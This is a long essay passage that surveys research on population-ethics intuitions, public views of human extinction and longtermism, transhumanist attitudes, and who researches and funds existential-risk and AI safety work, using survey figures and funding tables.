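Total utilitarians think extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent a vast number of happy lives. Many philosophers don't see this as a loss. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Most who share this intuition still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be full of suffering. Philosophers call this pair of judgements "the asymmetry".

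*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary people agree, in nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants in the United States. In one experiment, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated whether adding one more person would make the world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

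The average answer was 5.06 when the new person was extremely happy and 3.08 when the new person was extremely unhappy. These averages lay about 1.07 and 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) from the neutral point. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On average, participants therefore didn't share Narveson's neutrality. They also showed no sign of the asymmetry, since they judged that a happy person improved the world about as much as an unhappy one worsened it.

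A second experiment with 369 people showed the same pattern. Participants rated adding a happy person to an empty world at 5.64 (effect size 1.41) and adding one to a world of ten billion at 4.74 (0.69). They could also answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2% did.

The economist Dean Spears had got a similar result in a 2019 study, which Caviola and colleagues describe. Participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one were both morally relevant to the decision, while 15% thought that only the prospect of a miserable life was.

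At least for the United States, these results count against Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that this part of total utilitarianism strikes most people as odd. But the participants said only that a world with one more happy person is better, not how much better or that anyone has a duty to create such a person. The bednet calculation depends on the much stronger premise that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death.

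Other researchers doubt how far the finding extends. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, calls the paper a strong start that needs follow-up work. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, is only weakly confident that people really reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

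There is some evidence for such dependence. When Caviola and colleagues asked about whole populations instead of single additions, participants gave suffering more weight than happiness. In one experiment, 474 people said how much happiness a population would need for its existence to be better than its non-existence. One group gave the share of people who would have to be happy, and the other gave the share of time everyone would have to be happy. Both groups were told that happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like being tortured. The average answer was about 75% in both groups.

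Torture may be more intense than love, so 278 people in a later experiment answered the same two questions about mild feelings and were told that the good and bad ones were equally strong. The average answer dropped to about 61%, still well above half. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50% or 51%, the answers a classical utilitarian would give because they weigh happiness and suffering equally.

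People become much more demanding when they imagine creating a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes another study by Caviola's group, which asked people what ratio of happy to unhappy lives they would require before pushing a button to create a new world. The average was about 100 to 1, though a few very large answers can greatly raise an average, and the result supports the Center's own view that the worst outcomes should take priority. Even so, settling other planets seems more like pushing that button than like adding one happy person to an existing world, so someone who gives the total utilitarian answer about adding one person may still oppose space settlement.

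### How large should a happy population be?

Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people whether a larger or a smaller civilisation should exist if only one could. Both would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no resource or overpopulation problems. Some participants were told that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and others that everyone was unhappy. They answered on a scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the larger civilisation.

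Participants preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000 (an average of 5.12). Their preference for the larger civilisation was weaker when the choice was between one million and ten million people (4.33), and they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71, an effect size of 0.14). The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million, roughly the population of a large city. For unhappy civilisations, the preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers rose.

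Some participants still worried about crowding despite the instructions, and the question did not specify whether other human civilisations would exist elsewhere. Without these two problems, participants might accept larger populations. But 1.5 million people is far below the 10⁴⁵ lives in the Milky Way estimate.

Many participants seem to care about average happiness as well as the total. In another experiment, 825 participants compared a population of 4,000 at a happiness level of 60 with one of 6,000 at a level of 40, or the same numbers in millions or billions. Total happiness was equal, but the group judging happy populations strongly preferred the smaller, happier one (effect size 1.21). Only 47% of all participants noticed that the totals were equal. Those who answered every check question correctly showed the same preference, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain it.

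A further experiment with 461 participants set the two principles against each other. The first civilisation always had 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100. The second had many more people, who were less happy, but far greater total happiness. Half the participants were told to answer from the gut and half to think long and hard. The table gives the results for happy populations. An average answer above 4 favours greater total happiness, and one below 4 favours higher average happiness.

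| Second civilisation | Its total happiness, compared with the first | Gut answer | Considered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants would accept a small loss in average happiness for a much larger population, but not a large loss. When the average fell to 50, even a ten-thousandfold increase in population did little to persuade them. A total utilitarian should find the last row of the table the easiest choice.

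Careful thought moved every answer towards the larger total, by between a quarter and seven-tenths of a point (last column), but in the last three rows participants still favoured the higher average afterwards. A defender of total utilitarianism could argue that longer thought might move the answers further. The mean answers also hide a lot of disagreement. Answers in the last row had a standard deviation of about 2 on a seven-point scale, so a fair number of people probably did choose the billion.

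Before the analysis, Caviola and colleagues removed 159 people from this last experiment, about a quarter of those who signed up, because they misunderstood the happiness scale. Most of them thought that level 0 meant extreme unhappiness, when it meant feeling neither good nor bad. The main pattern was the same with them included, but such a common misunderstanding is another reason to be careful about treating any of these figures as evidence of settled moral views.

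### Transhumanists and their technologies

Evidence about transhumanism is thinner. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, received 760 responses from members. Cremer and Kemp, who call it the most recent high-quality survey of transhumanists, report that 90% of respondents were men and the median age was between 30 and 33.

These results show that the organisation's active members came from a narrow group. The results can't show how common transhumanism is, because everyone who took part had already joined a transhumanist association. People who join an association can also differ a good deal from those who only sympathise with its cause, so the sympathisers may include more women and older people.

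The 2020 survey of philosophers at least includes people with no prior interest in the subject. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the philosophers' answers to several questions about technologies and ideas that transhumanists care about. The remaining respondents to each question gave other answers, such as that they were undecided.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | 64.2% | 19.5% |
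| Would you choose immortality? | 44.9% | 41.3% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | 13.3% | 76.9% |

The narrow lead for immortality is probably an illusion. Bourget and Chalmers gave this question to a random sixth of respondents as part of their compulsory set, and others could choose to answer it as an extra. The volunteers were more often men, and men were more likely to want immortality. Among people for whom the question was compulsory, 36.7% said yes and 44.1% said no. After a further correction for gender and field of specialisation, the figures were 35.3% and 45.9%. (These percentages include people who skipped the question, which lowers both.)

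The answers don't show a transhumanist bloc either. Philosophers who believe in God were less likely to approve of genetic engineering. But those who think design explains why the universe is suited to life were more likely to choose immortality, and some of them may have been thinking of heaven. A philosopher who chose immortality could be a transhumanist who hopes for medical progress or a devout Christian who rejects transhumanism.

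The answers about mind uploading, or moving a person from a brain to a computer, are more directly relevant to the techno-utopian future. Most respondents thought that a person whose brain was replaced this way would die. If they are right, nobody alive today could join a digital civilisation by being copied into it. The civilisation might still be good for the digital minds created there, but only if they are conscious. In 2020, fewer than two in five respondents accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, though even fewer rejected it.

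The experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, would give you any experiences you liked, and they would seem real to you. Cremer and Kemp complain that techno-utopian writers offer pleasurable and often virtual experiences in which purpose, love and justice play no central role. Three-quarters of philosophers would refuse such an offer for themselves, but they wouldn't necessarily object to every virtual future. A digital society could contain real friendships and achievements, which the machine only simulates. Bourget and Chalmers add in *Editors' thoughts* that the machine has many versions and that they left respondents to fill in the details.

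Genetic engineering has by far the most support, but answers to that question are the weakest evidence about transhumanist views. Calling something permissible only means that it isn't wrong. A person could approve of editing genes to prevent an inherited disease and still hope that our descendants remain recognisably human. Transhumanists also claim that going beyond present human limits is valuable, and none of these questions tests support for that claim.

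Some people who accept the technologies would also object to what the space-faring civilisation does with them. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about environmental ethics, 50.7% of respondents favoured a view that doesn't put humans at the centre, and 42.2% favoured one that does. Those in the first group have at least one reason to resist turning the Earth into computing hardware, even if the minds running on it would be happy.

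### The people missing from the surveys

Most of humanity is barely represented in these figures. Of the 1,785 philosophers in the 2020 survey, 1,004 worked in the United States and 203 in Britain. Brazil, Singapore and Hong Kong had 12 each, South Africa six and Mexico five. India, mainland China and Nigeria don't appear on the list of countries, which means they had at most five respondents each. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only philosophers who had published in English.

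Bourget and Chalmers also included no questions from non-Western traditions, because they couldn't find any that suited a multiple-choice format and that enough respondents would know. They accept the criticism that the survey was strongly skewed towards certain traditions. A Confucian or Buddhist philosopher had to choose from theories developed by Europeans and Americans, or write in an alternative.

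The samples from the general public have similar gaps. All of Caviola and colleagues' participants lived in the United States. The people who filled in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale did small paid tasks online, and about 80% had been to college. Research on adding happy people and on ideal population size has included almost no very poor people, people who don't use the internet, or people in most of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

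Researchers have begun to use the Oxford scale in other languages. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* keeps the nine statements and the seven-point answers, so its scores are fairly easy to compare with the original ones. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* uses a Chinese version with six-point answers and no neutral option, so its scores are difficult to compare directly.

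Results from the Chinese version nevertheless hint that moral views may be organised differently in different places. Its nine statements together had a reliability of 0.89, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions. The two halves, which cover impartial concern and acceptance of harm, had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.86. If the halves were unrelated, as they nearly were in Kahane and colleagues' public samples, the reliability of the whole would be only about 0.7. They must therefore be much more strongly correlated in the Chinese version, as they are among moral philosophers. However, this may be because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, since all nine statements are worded so that agreement counts as utilitarian.

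## How does the public judge human extinction and the claims of future people?

The experiments in the last section mostly concerned how many people should live in imaginary worlds. Researchers have also asked people about the survival of our own species. About seven in ten say that human extinction would be bad, and most want more done to prevent it. Far fewer would put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or poverty. Most don't see the loss of future generations as the worst part of extinction unless a researcher mentions those generations.

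### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts only deaths must choose the former, which is 99 times as large. Parfit chose the latter, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might then last a very long time. He expected most people to disagree with him.

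Philosophers often cited this prediction, but nobody had tested it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019). Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to make the comparison. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. This should have made Parfit's answer easier to give, since the second difference now involved the deaths of a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth.

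Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. In the British group that saw the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave this ranking. As Parfit expected, only a minority of them thought the second difference was greater (23%, compared with 19% in the American group).

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the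 second difference was greater.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, the immediate harm seems smaller and the end of the species matters more. (In the American sample, the effect of the infertility version was too small to rule out chance.)

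The reminder adds almost no new information, since everyone knows that extinction would leave no human future. It still doubled the share who gave Parfit's answer in both countries, so many people who saw the plain version were probably not thinking about the future at all. But the reminder is one-sided, because it mentions the one consideration that favours that answer. A reminder about the grief and suffering of the dying might have had the opposite effect.

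The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, but many people doubt that the future will be that good. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse. So someone can agree with Parfit that losing a wonderful future would be the worst part of extinction without expecting such a future.

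The last column of the table is the most direct evidence that people committed to this cause judge extinction differently from the public. Schubert and colleagues recruited this small sample of 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and included only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Even in this selected sample, the gap with the public shrank from more than 60 percentage points to between 18 and 28 when everyone imagined the same excellent future. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people imagining different futures.

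People may also want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to total well-being. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that participants preferred a small, long-lived humanity (for example, one million people at a time for 300,000 years) to a larger one that ended sooner. If both contained the same number of equally happy lives, a total utilitarian would have no preference.

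### A high priority, but not the highest

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much people want done about the risk. They ran five studies with 2,147 participants, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. In the three surveys, between 66% and 70% said extinction within about a century would be bad, between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

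In the first American survey, 63% of 185 participants agreed that governments and society as a whole should put reducing the risk of human extinction above everything else. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

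The rankings behind that average varied widely. Their standard deviation was 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues, compared with about 2.3 if people had placed extinction at random. Many participants must therefore have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

People rank extinction low even though they think it could happen. The median estimate of its chance this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The American figure is close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues quote from a survey of 80 experts. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

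A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Indifference to the unborn therefore can't fully explain the high threshold. Participants may doubt that more money would reduce the risk by much. Over 90% of the Americans who were asked thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask by how much. Participants may also believe that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help.

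Some participants may not have had a settled view. In the first American survey, 71% named a threshold higher than their own estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not yet be the top priority. Yet 63% of the same sample had agreed that it should be, so at least 34% must have given both answers.

Two experiments tested whether better reasoning would lead people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by saying how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about this smaller disaster lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on their later choice between spending to prevent extinction and spending on healthcare, education and other current problems.

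In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an outcome's probability by its size, the method behind the bednet calculation. Most of them applied it correctly in practice questions. Their priorities didn't change either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among participants without the training.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that the public would agree with longtermists if it understood expected value, though the lesson lasted only a quarter of an hour. Schubert and colleagues had found that people who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggested that deliberation might lead more people to that view. Even if it does, people who find extinction uniquely bad may not want to spend more on preventing it.

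Participants in the two experiments also answered nearly the same question differently. They chose between working on extinction and working on current problems on a scale from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favouring extinction work. The control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it occurred, while those in the second had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. This may explain the different averages, but Coleman and colleagues didn't set out to test that explanation.

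Estimates of the risk are just as unstable. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, participants gave a time frame for extinction instead of a probability, and only 3% chose a hundred years or less.

Mild poll questions about AI can attract wide agreement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing with this did not require giving anything up. The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) compares this poll with a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

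### Are a quarter of Americans longtermists?

Psychologists at Boston College and the University at Albany have tried to measure support for longtermism directly. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) collected statements from *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* and added some written by ChatGPT. They kept the seven statements, out of 28, whose answers best matched the answers to the rest. One of the seven is that having a good influence on the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Another is that it is important to think about the long-term effects of what we do.

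Almost everyone agrees with such statements, with an average answer of 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7. On an earlier version with 17 statements, people who called themselves longtermists averaged 5.85, slightly higher than the 5.57 average for everyone else.

Syropoulos and colleagues selected statements by a method that makes a scale consistent, but this removed the ones that would best separate a longtermist from someone who is merely prudent. One was "We should reorient our moral priorities towards the vast future of humanity". Another said that it doesn't matter whether future people come into being. Rejecting that claim is central to the longtermist case against extinction.

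To get more varied answers, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 903 people to respond with a particular date in mind. Participants who first saw the statements with a date 10,000 years away agreed as strongly as those who first saw them with a date 100 years away. Agreement fell with distance only when the same person answered for several dates, especially if the nearest came first. Many people seem to have been endorsing a general attitude to the future without thinking of a particular period.

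The claim that roughly 25% of Americans are longtermists comes from a later version. In *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), participants rated each statement from 0 to 100 for four dates, from 1,000 to one million years ahead. They counted as longtermists if they averaged at least 75 for the nearest date and no less for any later one. Longtermists made up 27%, 25% and 21% of three of the samples. More recent work by the same researchers puts the figure at roughly 20%.

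The cut-off produces some odd results. Someone who gives 76 for every date passes, while someone who gives 100 for the first and 99 for the last fails. The samples came from Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys, so the percentage may not hold for the whole country. Syropoulos and colleagues use "longtermists" to mean people with unusually high concern for both near and distant generations, not members of the movement.

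Whether these people are longtermists depends on the definition. A person who sincerely agrees with the statement about a key moral priority, even for a date a million years away, meets MacAskill's definition. But agreeing with the seven statements can't show support for strong longtermism, because none of them mentions a competing priority.

In a pilot study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, respondents read one argument that helping people in need today should come first, and another that influencing how the distant future goes matters much more than anything else. DM reports in *Longtermism summary* that respondents on average supported the first, while answers to the second clustered around the midpoint. DM suspects that many people didn't know what to make of the longtermist argument, so the midpoint answers may reflect confusion more than neutrality.

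*Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present?*, a larger study with a representative sample of 1,100 Americans, had similar results. People more concerned about future generations gave them more moral weight, but this link was much weaker when concern for the future had to come at the expense of the present. The study questions whether researchers should treat such concern as longtermism.

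Brief exposure to the arguments can also shift people's views. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), watching ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill raised people's scores on the scale by 0.43 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.21 in another. Reading four pages of his book raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second. These changes were modest and measured immediately afterwards, but they suggest that low support partly reflects unfamiliarity with the arguments.

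### Future people, larger populations and other planets

A survey done as research for *What We Owe the Future* separated the more popular longtermist ideas from the less popular ones. In the survey, 403 college-educated Americans read two passages and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The first passage argued that future generations matter as much as we do, that society neglects them, and that we can help them, for instance by preventing extinction. The second argued that we should create as many wonderful lives as we can without harming people already alive, and eventually spread through the galaxy.

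| Statement | Average agreement (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| We should do more to help future generations | 6.03 |
| People in the distant future matter as much as people alive today | 5.79 |
| The argument of the first passage | 5.50 |
| I hope humanity will spread to other solar systems | 4.71 |
| The argument of the second passage | 4.28 |
| I would accept taxes five percentage points higher to benefit only future generations | 4.25 |

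The answers probably overstate support, since participants had just read a one-sided case and many people tend to agree with friendly-sounding statements. The relative support for each item is more informative. Support was high for the equal importance of future people and close to neutral for both the tax and the larger population. Participants also slightly preferred a civilisation of one billion people to an equally happy one of ten billion, as Caviola and colleagues' participants did.

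Even people who liked the space-faring future rarely gave the total utilitarian reason for it, which is that more people would get to exist. Of the 75 participants who most strongly hoped for settlement of other solar systems, only one gave that reason, while 35 mentioned wonder, discovery or human potential and 28 thought our survival required it. When participants explained whether we can affect the world a thousand years from now, more than half wrote about climate change and the environment. Perhaps few were thinking of the risks from AI and engineered viruses that worry Ord most.

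Women agreed more than men that distant future people matter equally (5.97 against 5.61), while men were more favourable to the passage about population and space (4.60 against 3.95). In the Rethink Priorities pilot, men also rated the longtermist argument higher. Women made up only 14% of the committed group that Schubert and colleagues studied. Members of a mostly male field may therefore find the passage's vision of the future more natural than the public does, even if the public cares just as much about future people.

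### How far ahead people look

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (2026), Law, Young and Syropoulos asked how far into the future people's concern extends. They surveyed two groups of 499 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, race and party. The first group gave their own views, and the second guessed the average American's. Answers could go up to 50 generations of 25 years each.

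| | Own view | Guess about other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Generations that deserve at least some moral concern | 28 | 21 |
| Generations to consider in society's decisions | 17 | 13 |
| Generations to consider in government decisions | 16 | 13 |

Law and colleagues think that people who wrongly believe their concern for future generations is unusual may keep quiet about it, and that politicians then hear too little demand for long-term policies. In an article for The Conversation, Law and Syropoulos add that this concern doesn't divide Americans by party as climate policy does.

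The gap may also arise because people overstate their own concern, which would make others seem to underestimate it. People often think themselves more generous than average. Law and colleagues reply that people who think their concern is unusual have no reason to fake it to fit in. But they might still exaggerate it to stand out, or without noticing.

The averages are also far from most people's answers. Responses about moral concern had a standard deviation of 21 generations, close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 50 with an average of 28. Many participants must have chosen only a generation or two, and many others the maximum.

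Even the average of 28 generations, the point where concern disappears completely, is only 700 years. For government decisions, the average horizon was about 400 years, which is far longer than most governments plan for but tiny beside the million years in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. But nobody could choose a horizon beyond 1,250 years, so the study can't show how many people care about everyone who will ever live.

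### Fairness between generations in seven countries

Most of these studies took place in the United States. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,619 people in Japan, China, India, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, France and the United States. Participants rated twelve principles about what we owe future people from 0 (highly inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). The table shows five of these principles, with their rank among the twelve in four of the countries.

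| Principle | Average in all seven countries | US | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean for future people | 5.21 | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Avoid harming future people | 5.10 | 1st | 2nd | 8th | 5th |
| Make sure our actions don't end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 9th |
| Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.84 | 11th | 9th | 9th | 7th |
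| Ensure that future people are as well off as we are | 4.71 | 8th | 12th | 11th | 11th |

Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that people in all seven countries share a core wish to prevent irreversible harm and keep society going, while their views about distributing benefits between generations vary more. The average scores support this only loosely. Every principle in the table scored close to 5 ("appropriate"), so small differences could move a principle several places in the ranking. In India, maximising total well-being ranked slightly above preventing the end of humanity. The online samples in the poorer countries also overrepresented young people and city dwellers.

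Of the twelve principles, maximising total well-being is the closest to total utilitarianism. It ranked tenth overall, but people did not reject it. They were not told that the total might be highest in a future with vastly more people, an implication that many participants in other studies disliked.

Hiromitsu and colleagues then asked which principles people would find persuasive if a government used them to defend a climate tax, a tax to reduce public debt, or a ban on developing an advanced technology such as AI. For the technology ban, 36% chose avoiding harm and 33% chose the survival of humanity, compared with 24% for maximising total well-being. Depending on the policy, between 9% and 13% found no principle persuasive. Many of these people had approved of the principles in the abstract, but when they explained their answers, they often objected to the tax or the ban. In the climate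 case, 18% of them mentioned tax, compared with under 3% of other participants.

### Concern is common, but overriding priority is not

The survey results fit part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism and undermine another part. Most respondents want to prevent extinction, so the goal is not confined to a small elite. Their reasons include duties to future generations and the loss of human progress. A government could use these reasons to justify spending more on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, without mentioning total utilitarianism or digital minds.

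Support is much weaker for giving the far future priority over urgent problems today. Few of the studies made people choose between the two, and in those that did, support usually dropped to around the midpoint or below. Someone who wants to move money from hospitals to preventing extinction because future people could outnumber us can't claim the public already agrees.

Adding a reminder, a word such as "alongside" or a price to a survey can change the result so much that both longtermists and their critics can find a survey that seems to support them. A survey would be a better guide to a particular decision if it told people what the decision would cost, what it might achieve and who would pay, and then asked whether they would accept it.

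## Who works on existential risk, who funds it, and what influence has it had on policy?

Cremer and Kemp's objection matters more because the people they criticise have money and access to governments. Men in Britain and the United States write much of the research, one married couple seems to provide most of the grant money for AI safety, and governments have taken advice from people whom the field's donors support. Some of that advice now appears in laws and official plans, but these show little sign of techno-utopian values.

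### The effective altruists

Nobody has counted everyone who works on existential risk. The best-documented related group is the effective altruism movement, which Rethink Priorities surveys regularly. The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. About 34% lived in the United States, 14% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe, while around 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. About 70% leaned left politically and fewer than 5% leaned right. Among those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one of the world's top 25.

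The movement has become a little more demographically diverse. In 2014, 76% of survey respondents were men, and in 2017, 88.5% were white. But respondents choose to take part, and nobody knows the movement's true composition, so small changes between surveys may mean little.

Effective altruists stand out more for their moral views than for their age or sex. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) reports that 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, especially its utilitarian form. In 2020, 30.6% of philosophers did. About 86% of the effective altruists were also atheist, agnostic or non-religious, a much higher share than in the world population.

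The 2019 question offered four answers without defining them, so the results don't show how many respondents were total utilitarians. Some may have been negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering and may see no loss in a universe without people. Others may have used "consequentialist" loosely, to mean that they care about results.

Members' spending preferences fit the techno-utopian description less well than their moral labels do. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises responses from roughly 1,850 people to the 2024 survey. On average, they would give 35.0% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to people who need help now, and 24.3% to animals that need help now. The longtermist share was only slightly higher among highly engaged members, at 38.9%. A movement made up of strong longtermists would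 surely have produced a larger figure, though the average could include a minority who would give everything to the far future.

Ballan also reports that people who endorsed longtermism, or who thought digital minds would matter greatly in future, gave more priority to AI risk. Support for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons was only weakly related to either view. So these contested values may help explain why effective altruists worry about AI, but they explain much less of the interest in other catastrophes.

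### The researchers

Most effective altruists don't study existential risk. Fewer than one in five respondents in 2024 named research as their main career strategy, and some of those presumably study poverty or farm animals. Many people who write about climate catastrophe or pandemics may have no connection to the movement.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, studied the field through its publications. They searched a large database, found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and clustered those with similar reference lists. After they discarded unrelated clusters, such as one where "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness, 1,105 documents in ten clusters remained.

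About 75% of the authors were men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications, whereas 48% of effective altruists live in those countries. The researchers therefore seem at least as narrow a group as the survey respondents. The share of men varied widely by subject. It was about 85% among authors on food security and resilience, but close to half among those on pandemics and biotechnology.

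Jehn, Kemp and colleagues sorted the field's literature into ten clusters, which give some clues to authors' moral views, though the study did not ask about them. One cluster is devoted to transhumanism, which has no direct bearing on understanding or managing catastrophes. Jehn and colleagues attribute its presence partly to the transhumanist ties of early researchers such as Bostrom. Yet many of the most prolific authors now work on food security, including how to feed people after a global disaster, and the field has moved from philosophical discussion towards more specific problems. Its output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

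The founders' works, including Bostrom's 2002 paper and Ord's *The Precipice*, are still the most prominent. This gives Cremer and Kemp some support, since researchers in most of the clusters still cite the founding texts, probably for their definitions. But a researcher can work on emergency food for an entire career and cite Bostrom in the first paragraph of a paper without having any interest in posthumanity.

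AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may be a narrower group still. In a 2024 survey of about 125 of them, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Around 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative.

Surveys of leaders can make the field look more uniform than it is. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one commenter warned that the group surveyed was "heavily selected" for the outlook of effective altruism and its best-known offices. Another accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

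### Where the money comes from

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database and found over $196 million for AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. The total of about $332 million covers the organisation's whole history, and not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin had also funded work in the field.

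The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 despite support from donors. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising for several years.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any previous year. Over $200 million came from outside donors, and most of the rest from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants for technical research on AI safety more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

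The fullest current list of donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers only AI safety. Manifund, a funding platform, last updated it on 1 November. The table gives the bulletin's estimates and each funder's share of the listed 2025 total of about $566 million.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share of listed total | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion |
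| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 3% | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million |
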